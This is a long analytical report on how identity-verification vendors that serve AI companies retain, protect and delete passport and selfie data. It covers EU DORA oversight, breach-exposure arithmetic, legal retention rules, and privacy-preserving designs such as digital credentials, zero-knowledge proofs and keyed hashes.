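The US banking guidance has more force, because regulators examine banks and expect banks' contracts with important suppliers to make the outsourced work subject to examination too. An identity vendor that serves American banks may therefore have faced closer scrutiny than an AI company would give it, at least of its work for the banks.

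The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further, and addresses concentration directly. Since January 2025 it has required financial firms to manage their technology suppliers under common rules, including keeping a register of their contracts. EU authorities use the registers to find suppliers on which many firms depend. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria for calling a supplier critical: the effect on the financial system if it failed, the importance of the firms that use it, the concentration of reliance on it, and how easily firms could replace it. Purely domestic suppliers are exempt, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

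In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers. Supervisors can investigate and inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, they can publicize the refusal and, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using it. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties, which shows the need for some supervision (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). However, Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

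No specialist identity vendor is among the 19, which are mainly cloud, data centre, network and financial technology companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, but officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, indicated there that AI companies were interested in joining. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable.

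DORA reaches identity checks indirectly. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud are on the list and are Persona's sub-processors, so EU supervisors can examine the cloud services that Persona relies on, but those examinations don't cover how Persona sets up its own databases or who can open them. DORA also requires banks in the EU to vet any identity vendor they use.

Designating an identity vendor as critical under DORA would only partly help AI users. DORA exists to keep financial services running, so supervisors would ask whether banks could still check customers during an outage. The number of AI companies using a vendor would not count towards its importance. Better security at the vendor would probably benefit all its clients, but supervisors would not check whether Claude's or ChatGPT's deletion settings were on.

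### What an AI company should demand

The banking regulators suggest that clients can gain bargaining power by negotiating together, and that they can share the work of due diligence as long as each one considers its own use of the vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this with Persona, for example by paying for one thorough inspection instead of two shallow ones. Whether it acts alone or with others, an AI company should ask an identity vendor for:

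- automatic deletion from the first check onwards, covering images, extracted text, cases, exports and logs, with a regular test that deleted records are gone
- security keys or another phishing-resistant login for every employee, contractor and client account that can open identity records, including through support and logging tools
- API keys that expire quickly, work only from approved network addresses and trigger an alert when someone downloads records in bulk
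- the full SOC 2 Type 2 report, with confidentiality and privacy included, and a penetration test that covers support systems and test servers
- continuous scans for exposed servers and stolen staff logins, with the results open to the client
- access logs that go back at least two years and contain no identity data, since Sumsub took 18 months to find its intrusion
- a first warning within 24 hours of a suspected breach, a separate deadline for the list of affected users, and a joint drill every year
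- a current list of subcontractors that shows which of them store documents or faces, and for how long
- a liability cap that reflects the number of people whose records the vendor holds, backed by insurance
- the right to inspect and to leave without penalty, with written deletion dates for backups and subcontractors' copies

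## How long do identity records need to be kept?

An AI company that asks its vendor to delete identity records automatically also has to choose how long the vendor keeps them. Companies keep these records to handle appeals, detect fraud and duplicate accounts, complete audits, respond to legal demands and comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Most of these purposes require the result of the check and a few facts about it, but not a picture of someone's passport.

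### What each purpose requires

If software rejects a genuine licence, a reviewer may need to see the picture, but a user who appeals can usually photograph the licence again. The first picture matters mainly when the company suspects a forgery, because a new photo can't show what the user originally submitted. With a 30-day deadline for appeals, a company could delete most images after a month and keep only those in dispute. OpenAI has less need to keep images from its developer checks for this purpose because its staff can't override a result by hand, although it may offer appeals for some checks.

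Vendors also use old records to recognise repeat offenders and new kinds of forgery. Among other things, Entrust uses face data to check whether it has verified a person before, look for signs that someone is coercing them, and improve its service. Vendors could do much of this with face templates, device data and notes on forgers' methods, and keep images long-term only from checks that failed or looked suspicious.

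Deleting images from successful checks can make faulty checks harder to redo. When OpenAI found the fault in Daybreak Blue's verification, it withdrew access from some users and told them to reapply. A company with stored images might be able to repeat the check without interrupting anyone's work, depending on the fault. But it would have to keep every honest user's passport photo in case its software later proved unreliable, and asking some users for a new photo seems the smaller burden.

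To enforce a limit of one account per person, OpenAI has to recognise people who have already verified, possibly years later. It can do this by storing a scrambled document number or a face template instead of a picture, though a face template is also sensitive.

An auditor needs evidence that the company ran the check, such as the date, the type of document and the test results. Ping Identity's *Privacy and compliance for PingOne Verify* describes an audit trail that keeps timestamps and scores after Ping has deleted the personal data. To check the software's accuracy, an auditor could examine a sample of recent images before the vendor deletes them.

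A company must preserve relevant records once it receives a court order or expects a lawsuit, but it generally has no duty to keep copies of passports in case the police ask for them. Persona and Entrust both make exceptions to their deletion limits for legal demands. A company that fears a lawsuit over face scans needs proof that the user consented, but it can delete the scan.

The best argument for keeping selfies is that they could help identify impostors. Suppose someone uses a stolen passport to get looser cyber safeguards and then attacks a hospital. The name and document number would lead the police to the passport's owner, and the selfie, unless it was a deepfake, might be the only picture of the impostor. The investigation could begin months after the identity check, and a vendor with a short retention period would have deleted the selfie by then. This argument applies mainly to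 accounts with access to the most dangerous capabilities, but their users are also the people a thief or spy agency would most like to identify.

Banks have the firmest duties to keep identity records. Zyphe quotes the US rule, which requires a bank that relies on a document to record its type, number, place of issue and any issue and expiry dates, and to keep that record for five years. The rule does not require an image of the document. EU law is stricter and generally requires banks to keep copies of the documents for five years after the customer leaves.

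Banks' duties to keep identity records generally don't apply to AI companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. Sanctions law does apply to American AI companies and requires them to keep records of the transactions it covers for ten years, but a company can record the result of a sanctions search without keeping a passport photo.

| Purpose | What the company needs | Reasonable period | Does it apply to an AI company? |
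|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | The image, if the user disputes the result | About 30 days, or until the appeal ends | Yes |
| Fraud detection | Templates and device data, plus images from suspicious checks | Up to a year | Yes |
| Duplicate accounts | A scrambled document number or a template | As long as the account or ban lasts | Only if it limits accounts per person |
| Audits | Date, document type and test results | Until the next audit | Yes, though many audits are voluntary |
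| Legal demands | Whatever the demand covers | Until the case ends | Only once a demand or lawsuit is likely |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | A description of the document in the US, a copy in the EU | Five years, by law | Generally no |

The first four periods are estimates of what each purpose needs, and no law sets them.

### What vendors and AI companies publish

Published limits range from "immediately" to three years, and some companies publish none:

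| Check | Data | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, identity checks | Face templates | Deleted on completion or within three years of the last interaction, as the client instructs |
| Persona, identity checks | ID photos and other data | As the client instructs, with no stated maximum |
| Persona, age checks | All personal data | Deleted immediately, unless the client directs otherwise |
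| Entrust, US users | Face and voice data | Up to 365 days |
| Entrust, US users | Photos and videos | Up to three years |
| Ping Identity | Images and personal data | 30 minutes by default |
| Roblox, a Persona client, according to the Miami Herald | Images | Deleted "immediately" after processing |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT age checks by Persona | ID or selfie | Within seven days |
| OpenAI, organisation verification | ID and selfie | None |
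| Anthropic, Claude identity checks | ID and selfie | None |

Persona and Entrust both mention a three-year limit, but they count it differently. Entrust counts from when the user submits a photo, so the end date is fixed. Persona counts from the person's last interaction with it, so someone who verifies once a year might never reach the limit unless the client has set a shorter one.

Both companies match documents to faces, but three years is more than 50,000 times as long as Ping's 30 minutes. Ping also offers a "zero-day" option for live services. Its subcontractor deletes images as soon as it has processed them, but Ping may keep its own copy available for up to 30 minutes so the client can collect the results. The client could also download the images in that time and keep them for years, so a short retention period at the vendor doesn't prove that no one still has them.

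OpenAI's seven-day limit for age checks shows that an AI company can work with a short retention period. Persona deletes data from such checks immediately by default, so OpenAI may have asked for a few extra days or may be quoting the longest case. For age checks through Stripe, OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?* promises that ID data is deleted immediately. Yet in November 2026, OpenAI's page on organisation verification still gave no retention period, although a developer may have to submit the same passport and selfie.

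Anthropic has been vaguer about retention. It says it decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its spokesperson would not tell reporters when Persona deletes it, according to the Miami Herald. CyberInsider found that the privacy policy that took effect on July 8 gives no retention periods for IDs, selfies, videos or face templates. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists periods for conversations, such as two years for the text of a chat flagged as a usage policy violation and seven for its safety scores, but has no entry for identity documents.

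In one version of its help page on identity checks, Anthropic says that Persona must delete the data in line with "the retention limits we've set", and may use it to improve its ability to prevent fraud. The version online on August 30, 2026 has neither statement. The contract may well contain a deletion limit, but users can't tell from the help page whether it is a week or three years. A retention period could also appear on the consent screen during the check.

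In September 2026 The Industry Group, which tracks companies that scan IDs in person, examined the published policies of 26 vendors that capture, read or verify government IDs at kiosks, counters and check-in desks. Ten of them published nothing about how long they keep ID images, according to Krebs on Security. Many vendors offered modes that store no image, but tended to make them hard to find in their documentation or reserve them for more expensive plans.

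The survey examined published policies, not what the vendors store, so the ten silent companies may delete everything immediately. Krebs went further on social media. According to Smalley, he said he had found more than two dozen verification companies that store scanned IDs, often by default. If he meant roughly the same vendors, the survey supports only part of that claim.

The Industry Group expects vendors to start advertising that they keep nothing and to charge extra for storage. That would reverse the incentive at IDScan, whose VeriScan software keeps every scan unless the client changes the settings.

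### How much would deletion have saved?

An intruder can copy the records already in storage, and then every new record until someone shuts the intruder out. So the number of exposed records is roughly the number of checks per month multiplied by the sum of the retention period and the intruder's dwell time, both in months.

Craig Allen Keefner of The Industry Group told Krebs on Security that IDScan handles more than 22 million scans a month. The intrusion lasted about five months, according to IDScan's dates. At that rate, about 110 million scans would have passed through during the intrusion, whatever the deletion rule. Scans already stored when it began would have added another 22 million under a 30-day retention period, or 264 million under a one-year period.

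| Retention period | Intruder shut out after one week | After one month | After five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 22 million | 110 million |
| 30 days | 27 million | 44 million | 132 million |
| One year | 269 million | 286 million | 374 million |

If an intrusion lasts five months, cutting retention from a year to 30 days would prevent 242 million exposures, while cutting it from 30 days to nothing would prevent only 22 million more. With 30-day retention, faster detection would help much more than eliminating retention, since shutting out the intruder after a week would reduce total exposures from 132 million to 27 million. But fast detection helps little if a vendor keeps everything for a year, because the intruder can take the archive in the first few days.

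These figures are upper estimates because they count scans rather than people and assume that every client sends full records to the cloud. IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* states that the exposed data depended on what each client chose to collect and store. The 153 million licences the seller advertised equal about seven months of scans. A complete copy of an archive with no deletion would probably have been much larger, so either many clients stored little or the intruder copied only part of the archive.

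The balance is different for an AI company with fewer checks and a long retention period. Suppose it verifies 100,000 people a month and its vendor keeps the images for three years. The archive would eventually hold 3.6 million records, and a five-month intrusion would expose those plus the 500,000 collected while it lasted. With OpenAI's seven-day limit, the archive would hold about 23,000 records, and the same intrusion would expose about 523,000 in total. The shorter limit would prevent 87% of the loss, and almost all the records still exposed would be ones collected during the intrusion.

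Very short retention periods can also make new records harder to copy. If a vendor keeps images for 30 days, an intruder who returns every 30 days can collect them all. If it keeps them for 30 minutes, the intruder has to return at least every half hour, or about 7,200 times in five months. Each visit gives the vendor another chance to notice the intrusion. This protection fails if the intruder controls the software that processes the images, because that software receives every image before it is deleted.

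A vendor that looks for bulk copying should be able to see it. At 22 million scans a month, someone copying everything would take more than 700,000 records a day. A dispensary has no reason to open that many, so a daily limit on each account could stop the copying on the first day.

Keefner argues that a kiosk can't become the source of a 153-million-record sale if it checks IDs and keeps nothing. He is right if the picture of the ID never leaves the kiosk. But if the kiosk sends the picture to a central server for checking, a hacker with access to that server could still build such a collection over seven months. Masnick (2026), in *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned*, instead concludes from the same theft that no age check can be safe.

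The arithmetic supports Masnick's distrust of deletion promises, but his conclusion does not follow for checks that send no document to a central server. IDScan already had a mode that stores much less data. Its guide *VeriScan* explains how to set the desktop software to delete each record within seconds and leave nothing in the application, in the online portal or on the computer's disk.

### What the law requires

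The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for deleting passport data. Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5, companies may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. Because this rule is one of the GDPR's basic principles, violations fall under the higher maximum fine. People can ask for earlier deletion, but a company may refuse if, for example, it needs the data to defend against a legal claim.

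The GDPR also requires a controller to tell people how long it will keep their data or, if that isn't possible, how it will decide. In their guidance on transparency, EU regulators reject a general promise to keep data for as long as necessary. Anthropic's statement that it keeps personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary" would probably not be enough if users received nothing more specific during the identity check.

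American deletion rules mostly protect face templates. Texas requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers, such as face geometry, within a reasonable time and no later than one year after their purpose has expired. If the identifiers were used with a document that another law requires the company to keep, the year starts when that duty ends, according to IDScan's *Biometric Data Policy*. Washington lets companies keep biometric identifiers only as long as reasonably necessary. Neither rule covers a photograph of a driving licence, according to Keefner.

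How long a company can keep a face scan depends largely on how it defines its reason for collecting the scan. If a Texan's scan serves only to confirm her identity once, the one-year period for deleting it starts when the check is complete. If the scan is also meant to detect fraud or duplicate accounts, the company could argue that this purpose lasts as long as she has an account, and that the year starts only when the account closes.

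Arizona's HB 2112, which applies to adult websites, is one of the few state age-check laws that forbid outright keeping the evidence used to check age. At least 27 states have passed age-verification laws for such sites, but Keefner says they currently do little to stop vendors from keeping scanned IDs indefinitely. He thinks lawmakers have focused on requiring checks and neglected deletion. None of these laws would have required IDScan to delete a licence scan from a car rental counter.

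Vendors and analysts disagree about what some states require. Keefner says that Illinois makes dispensaries scan every customer's ID but sets no retention period for the image. IDScan's guide *VeriScan* lists Illinois, Massachusetts and Nevada among the states that require a verification system to purge the data after the check. An Illinois dispensary that relied on Keefner could keep scans that, according to IDScan, it must delete.

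IDScan's *Data Processing Addendum* puts much of this legal risk on clients by requiring them to guarantee that they comply with biometric privacy laws, including any rules on retention and destruction. A small business therefore accepts responsibility for deletion, even though the software stores everything by default.

### The lawmakers' letter

On November 23, 2026, three Democrats and three Republicans in Congress wrote to the chief executives of IDScan, Persona, Clear, Intellicheck and ID.me, asking for details that many vendors don't publish. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies on data privacy practices* (2026) lists the signatories as Senators Brian Schatz, Marsha Blackburn, Andy Kim and Katie Britt and Representatives Kweisi Mfume and Pete Sessions.

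In a letter to ID verification companies about the Nexus breach, bipartisan lawmakers asked how each company collects, stores, shares and protects Americans' data, whether it sells the data, and whether it had suffered a breach involving government IDs in the past year (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*). They also urged the companies to collect, keep and share less data, look for weaknesses in their systems, and adopt zero-trust architectures, which check every request, even those from inside the company's own network. Finding weaknesses and adopting zero trust could prevent or shorten an intrusion, while keeping less data would reduce how much an intrusion could expose.

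Persona declined to comment to Otto, and IDScan and Intellicheck did not respond. ID.me and Clear gave statements, but neither included a retention period. A spokesperson for ID.me said that the company verifies people for 24 federal agencies, meets the government's security standards, and never sells, rents or trades personal data. Clear said that its service is always opt-in, that members can delete their data at any time, and that it doesn't sell biometric or sensitive data.

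Under Clear's promise, members have to ask for their data to be deleted. An analyst told Vending Times that when she re-enrolled three years after cancelling her Clear membership, the company still had her biometric data. Clear may have changed its practice since then, but her experience shows that cancelling an account does not necessarily delete its data.

The letter has no legal force, though a congressional committee could demand answers with a subpoena. Press coverage up to December 2 mentions no formal replies to it. Krebs pointed out that IDScan's public documentation already answers many of the questions.

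### How can a client check that records are gone?

Software often hides a deleted record first and erases it later. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, for example, it disappears from their history immediately, but Anthropic may take up to 30 days to remove it from its storage systems. A client should therefore ask its vendor both when a record disappears from the dashboard and when the last copy is erased.

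A client can run the retrieval test during the contract as well as when it leaves a vendor. A volunteer on the client's staff completes an identity check, and the client searches for the record after the retention period ends. The test covers only the systems the client can access.

A client can check whether a vendor deletes images on time by asking for the age of the oldest one in every place where the vendor or a subcontractor stores them. If the limit is 30 days and the oldest image is 400 days old, deletion has failed somewhere, unless a court order covers that image. An auditor can run the search instead of the vendor, so the client does not have to trust the vendor's answer. Ping's interface lets a client order the immediate deletion of a user's verified data, which helps with individual requests, but the same checks are still needed afterwards.

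Backups can add months to how long a vendor actually keeps records. If a vendor deletes images from its live system after seven days but keeps each backup for 90 days, an image can survive for 97 days. At VeriScan's volume, 90 days of backups would hold about 66 million scans, and an intruder who reached the backups could take those too. Estimates of how many records a breach could expose should therefore include the backup period.

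A vendor can make expired records in its backups unreadable, without rewriting the backups, by encrypting each person's record with a separate key and destroying that key when the record is due for deletion. This fails if the vendor also has a backup of the keys. To test the method, the vendor can restore an old backup on an isolated machine, with the client or an auditor watching, and try to open a record that is past its deletion date.

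Restoring a backup after a failure can bring deleted passport records back into the live system. The vendor can prevent this by keeping a list of the deleted records' reference numbers, without names or images, and repeating those deletions before it reopens the service.

Users in the EU can do a limited check on whether their identity records were deleted, because the GDPR lets them ask the AI company for a copy of their data. If a passport image comes back after the promised deletion date, the company has broken its promise. An empty reply is weaker evidence that the company kept it, since the people answering the request may not have searched the backups.

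## Can a person be verified without a vendor storing the documents?

Even if a vendor deletes images quickly, an intruder in its systems can copy each passport as it arrives. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues that outside companies should receive less identity data in the first place, as well as store less. Several designs reduce what the vendor stores, and some also reduce what it receives. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they change:

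| Design | What a thief would find in the checking company's storage | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed result | Results of checks, no images | A vendor that deletes promptly |
| Client-held keys | Images the thief can't read | An AI company that runs its own key service |
| Check on the phone | Results | Phones that resist tampering |
| Passport chip | Passport data and a portrait, unless deleted | A passport with a chip and a phone that can read it |
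| Digital credential | Only the facts requested | An official credential on the user's phone |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A yes-or-no answer | A wallet app that can produce the proof |
| Separate organisations | Identities without the services used, or the reverse | Organisations that don't share data |

### Delete the images and sign the result

The smallest change is for the vendor to delete the photographs as soon as it has made a decision, and to send the AI company a digitally signed result. The result might contain an account reference, the type of document, the date and the word "verified". Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An auditor could confirm years later, without seeing a passport, that the check took place.

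If a vendor deleted each document after checking it, an intruder would find no archive and could take only new documents as they arrived. A thief who stole the vendor's signing key could still forge results, so the key needs better protection than the results. Deletion also means nobody can re-examine the original image after a dispute or an attack. Ping Identity's default 30-minute retention and ChatGPT's age checks come close to this design.

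Users have to trust that a vendor has deleted their data. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, describes a provider that lets people reuse an earlier proof of age if they scan their face again. The provider could compare the two scans only if it had kept some data from the first.

### Let the client hold the keys

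If a vendor must keep images, it can encrypt each one with a separate key, then encrypt that key with a master key that only the AI company controls. To open an image, the vendor's software has to send a request to the AI company's key service to decrypt that image's key. The AI company can log these requests, limit them to a few hundred a day, or refuse them all during an incident.

If the client holds the encryption keys, a thief who copied the vendor's database or an old backup would get unreadable files. An intruder who took over a reviewer's account could still see whatever the reviewer can open, and would also see new images before the vendor encrypts them.

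An AI company that holds the encryption keys itself has to run a reliable key service. If the service fails, nobody can review appeals, and if the company loses the master key, the images can't be recovered. Large cloud providers already sell this kind of arrangement for other data. Anthropic says that the data Persona holds for it is encrypted in transit and at rest, but doesn't say who holds the keys. If Persona holds them, the encryption would not stop someone with a valid login from seeing the data.

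The vendor could go further and encrypt each image with the AI company's public key once the check is over. The vendor's staff could then no longer open the image, because only the AI company would hold the key that unlocks it. But the AI company would have to review appeals itself and protect the key to its users' passport images, which is work it hired the vendor to avoid.

### Check the document on the user's phone

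Software on the user's phone can read the document, run the liveness check and compare the faces, then send only the result. Neither the vendor nor the AI company would receive an image, so an intruder in their systems could not collect passport images, even over several months.

If the user's own phone makes the decision, a cheat can try to alter the software so that it always reports a match. Phones can counter this with attestation, in which a chip signs a statement that the app and operating system are unmodified. Attestation excludes some older or modified phones, and a skilled attacker can sometimes defeat it. Deciding on the phone also means the vendor can't compare a suspicious face or document with earlier ones.

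A study by Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari suggests that the user's device is hard to trust. The researchers compiled a sample of 154 sites from lists of the most visited adult sites in Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and identified 15 outside companies that checked ages for those sites. Ten of these companies estimated age from a selfie. The researchers tried to fool these ten with photographs, face filters, 3D models, videogame characters, deepfakes and recorded videos of adults, making up to three attempts per combination.

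Holding a screen up to the camera worked against five of the ten companies. Feeding in the picture through an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, worked against nine, and using a modified phone with a false camera feed worked against seven. A face filter like those in social media apps got past nine of the ten when the researchers used an emulator. The one company that blocked emulators accepted a deepfake from a modified phone.

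Document checks did somewhat better. Eight companies accepted ID documents, and four of those let through an obviously fake licence. The two that also required a matching selfie, as Persona does for Claude users, rejected the fakes and detected attempts to replace the camera feed. But the researchers deliberately used crude fakes, so these results don't show that either company would stop a professional forger. Yoti, which Anthropic reportedly uses for proof of age, was one of the 15, but the study doesn't link results to individual companies.

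Anyone who makes the verification decision on the user's phone has to solve the same problem with less help from a central server. This design is better suited to age checks, where a mistake lets one teenager through, than to controlling access to models that can write exploits.

### Read the passport's chip

Modern passports have a chip that holds the printed details, a portrait and a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone with short-range radio can read it, using a code derived from the printed lines at the foot of the photo page. The checker then verifies the signature with the country's published key. A forger can change the printing but can't produce a valid signature for the changed data. Many chips can also answer a challenge that a copied chip couldn't.

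The counterfeit IDs VerifTools sold for as little as nine dollars would fail a chip check, since a picture of a card has no chip. The checker still has to compare the document's portrait with a live face, because a stolen passport has a genuine chip.

Reading the chip protects the user's data only if the check happens on the phone or the vendor deletes the data at once, as Entrust promises for its separate chip-reading product. If the vendor stores the data, a thief who steals it gets a clean portrait and government-signed details that a buyer could confirm as authentic. Many people also can't use this method, because they have no passport and an ordinary American driving licence has a barcode but no such chip.

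### Present a digital credential

A digital credential is a signed digital statement about a person, such as a mobile driving licence, that the holder can present from a phone. The app that holds it is usually called a wallet. The AI company can check a credential itself, without a vendor or a photograph. One presentation works like this:

1. The licensing authority confirms the person's identity, usually from its existing records. The phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected hardware and sends the public one to the authority.
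2. The authority adds a random value, called a salt, to each fact (name, birth date, portrait and so on) and turns each salted fact into a hash, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It puts the hashes, the phone's public key and the expiry date in a list, signs the list and sends everything to the phone.
3. The AI company asks for particular facts and sends a fresh random number.
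4. The phone shows the user who is asking and for what. If she agrees, it sends those facts with their salts, the signed list, and its own signature on a message that includes the random number.
5. The AI company checks the authority's signature on the list. It then hashes each fact it received and looks for the same hash in the list, which shows that nobody has changed the fact.
6. Finally, the AI company checks the phone's signature using the public key in the list. Someone who had copied the credential would fail because they don't have the private key, and a recording of an earlier presentation would fail because the random number is new.

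Sending some facts and withholding others is called selective disclosure. The salts keep the withheld facts from being guessed. Without a salt, anyone who saw the hash of a hidden birth date could hash each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century until one matched.

*A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes the signed list for mobile licences, which use a format called mdoc. EU wallets must support both mdoc and a second format, SD-JWT VC, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (Fujie and Suzuki, 2026). Fujie and Suzuki timed both formats on a cloud server. Issuing a credential, presenting five of its 20 facts and checking the authority's signature took 0.265 milliseconds in total for mdoc and 0.298 for SD-JWT VC. These times leave out the network, the phone's own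 signature and the check for revoked credentials, but they show that the basic cryptography takes very little time.

A breach of the AI company would expose only the facts the company asked for and kept. If those were a name and birth date, a thief would get them but not a picture of a licence to show to a bank. The company should also delete the signed list after the check, because a thief could use the authority's signature to prove to buyers that the data is genuine.

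Websites can already request mobile licences and digital passports from a wallet through the Digital Credentials API, a standard interface that Google offers. Presenting one of these credentials shows that someone unlocked the right phone, but a service that also wants to know whose face is in front of the camera still has to run a liveness check.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Selective disclosure can still leave a person traceable, because the signed list and the phone's public key stay the same each time the phone presents the same credential. Two websites could compare them and discover that they have the same visitor, even if neither knows her name. The licensing authority could recognise its own signature and name her. Wallets can reduce matching between websites by collecting a batch of credentials with different keys and using each one once, but the authority could still recognise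 them all.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose a website must check on December 5, 2026 whether a visitor is at least 18. The visitor's phone privately runs the checks that the website would have run in steps 5 and 6, and tests whether the birth date falls on or before December 5, 2008. It then produces a proof that all of them succeeded. The website has the authority's public key, its own random number, the date and the proof. It never receives the birth date, the signed list or the phone's key, so it has nothing to compare with another site's records.

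Many older schemes for verifying people without storing their documents required authorities to issue a new kind of credential. Google's Longfellow system works with the signatures and hashes that existing mobile licences use (Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat, *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*). Google has built it into Google Wallet. In July 2025, Germany's Sparkasse savings banks, 343 institutions with more than 50 million customers, announced an age-check service for wallets with Google (Stapelberg 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). Google published the code and in September 2026 gave it to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe so that others could audit and adopt it independently of Google (Shelat 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*).

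The dating app Bumble, an early partner, would use digital IDs to verify identity and zero-knowledge proofs to verify age, according to Google. AI companies would probably have to separate the two checks in the same way. A proof can show that a ChatGPT user is an adult, but a company that wants to know a penetration tester's legal name has to receive the name.

Phones also need time to compute some proofs. One of the harder tasks is to show that the authority has not revoked a credential, without revealing which credential it is. *ShadowPath* (2026) measured a system for this in 200 trials on ten phones. With the faster of two proof methods, the median time was between one and ten seconds on nine phones and 10.43 seconds on the slowest, a Galaxy A54. The other method took more than ten seconds on every phone, and on one it used nearly five gigabytes of memory. A wait of several seconds seems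 acceptable for a one-time check but would be annoying at every sign-in.

### How to spot a second account without keeping the ID

A company that stored every licence number could recognise someone who verifies twice, as OpenAI's limit of one account per person requires, but anyone who stole its database would get the numbers. Hashing the numbers wouldn't protect them, because an eight-digit licence number has only 100 million possible values. A computer that makes a billion guesses a second could hash all of them in a tenth of a second and match the results against the stolen database.

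Salts don't solve this. If every record has its own salt, the same licence gives a different hash each time and the company can't spot the repeat. If all records share one salt, the company has to store it, and a thief who finds it can again work out a licence number from its hash in a tenth of a second.

A keyed hash solves this by mixing a long secret key into the calculation. The same licence number always gives the same code, but nobody can compute the code without the key. The company keeps the codes in its database and the key somewhere else, such as a hardware module or a separate organisation. To check a new user, its software sends the number to the key holder, gets the code back and searches for it in the database. A thief who has only the database can't test guesses, because a 256-bit key has far too many possible values to try. VeriScan's option to store a hash instead of the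 ID number protects the number only if the hash uses such a key.

An intruder might also gain access to the key service and send it guesses. A company that verifies 100,000 people a month needs about 3,300 codes a day, so it could cap the service at 5,000 a day. Trying all 100 million numbers would then take about 55 years. The cap wouldn't stop an intruder from looking up a person whose licence number they already had, perhaps from the IDScan theft. Each AI company should have its own key, so that a thief can't match the codes in one company's database with those in another's.

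The phone can even hide the licence number from the key holder. It converts the number into a point H on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number r and sends the result, rH. The key holder multiplies that by its secret key k and returns krH. The phone divides out r and is left with kH, which is the same every time for that licence. The key holder sees only rH, which looks random. But someone could enter an invented number, so the phone also needs to prove, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, that the number comes from a valid credential.

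None of these methods can recognise a person who uses a different document. Someone with a passport and a driving licence has two document numbers, and a renewed document may have a new number. The company could add a second code made from the name and birth date, but two people can share both, so a match should lead to a review and not an automatic ban. A wallet could do better by giving each service a permanent pseudonym for the user, computed from a secret that the authority ties to the person. She would have the same pseudonym whenever she returned to OpenAI, even with a new phone or document, and a different one at Anthropic.

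### Hide the service from the company that checks

In all these designs, a company that checks identities for several services may still learn which ones a person uses. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, 2026) describes an arrangement in which none of the four parties learns this: an identity provider, the service, a routing authority and an exchange that passes messages between them.

The user encrypts her credential so that only the identity provider can read it, and sends it to the exchange with a code that stands for the service she wants. The exchange passes the credential to the identity provider, which confirms that it is valid without learning which service she wants. The exchange gives the code to the routing authority, which knows which service the code stands for but not who the user is. The service receives an approval that does not include her name. A thief who stole all the data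 held by any one of these four parties would not learn that this user had visited that service.

The protection fails if certain pairs of parties pool their records or if one intruder gets into both. Anyone with both the identity provider's and the service's logs could also use timing to guess who owns an account, for example if the provider approved one person at 14:03 and the service opened one new account at 14:03. The design protects the link between a person and a service, but not the identity records themselves, since the identity provider still knows who its users are.

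France and Italy require adult sites to offer at least one age check that works on a similar principle, known as "double anonymity". Lavermicocca and colleagues found a check described that way on 29 of the 38 sites that checked ages in France, and on all four in Italy. In the United Kingdom, which doesn't require it, 40 of 69 sites had one. The researchers couldn't confirm the claims, because outsiders can't see what the companies exchange with each other and only one provider had published its code.

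They still recommend separating the identity check from the website. Every provider they examined had at least one weakness they could exploit, and none used a national digital ID or an EU wallet. They argue that when a single opaque process both checks identity and grants access, any improvement in accuracy reduces privacy. If an independent organisation did the strict check and passed on only the result, the website could benefit from the check without learning the person's name.

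An AI company could easily use this for age checks. It would suit fewer cases of verified access to cyber tools, since the company usually wants to know who the user is. But it could still keep a vendor from learning that a passport belongs to someone applying for those tools.

### The EU wallet at the end of 2026

The largest planned deployment of digital credentials is the EU Digital Identity Wallet. Every member state must offer its residents at least one by December 24, 2026. The wallet will be a free, voluntary phone app for proving identity, storing documents and sharing selected facts, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

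Most EU countries will miss the deadline for providing digital identity wallets. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered one. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker from the wallet company iGrant, covers 37 jurisdictions, including some outside the EU. On October 26, it listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official saying that practically no country would be ready in time.

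These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an app can work without being a certified wallet with every required function. Denmark's AltID, for example, can verify age and identity but doesn't yet do everything that an EU wallet must. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says each member state must provide a certified wallet by the end of the year, but the Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December. Early in 2026, ENISA wrote that no wallet was deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

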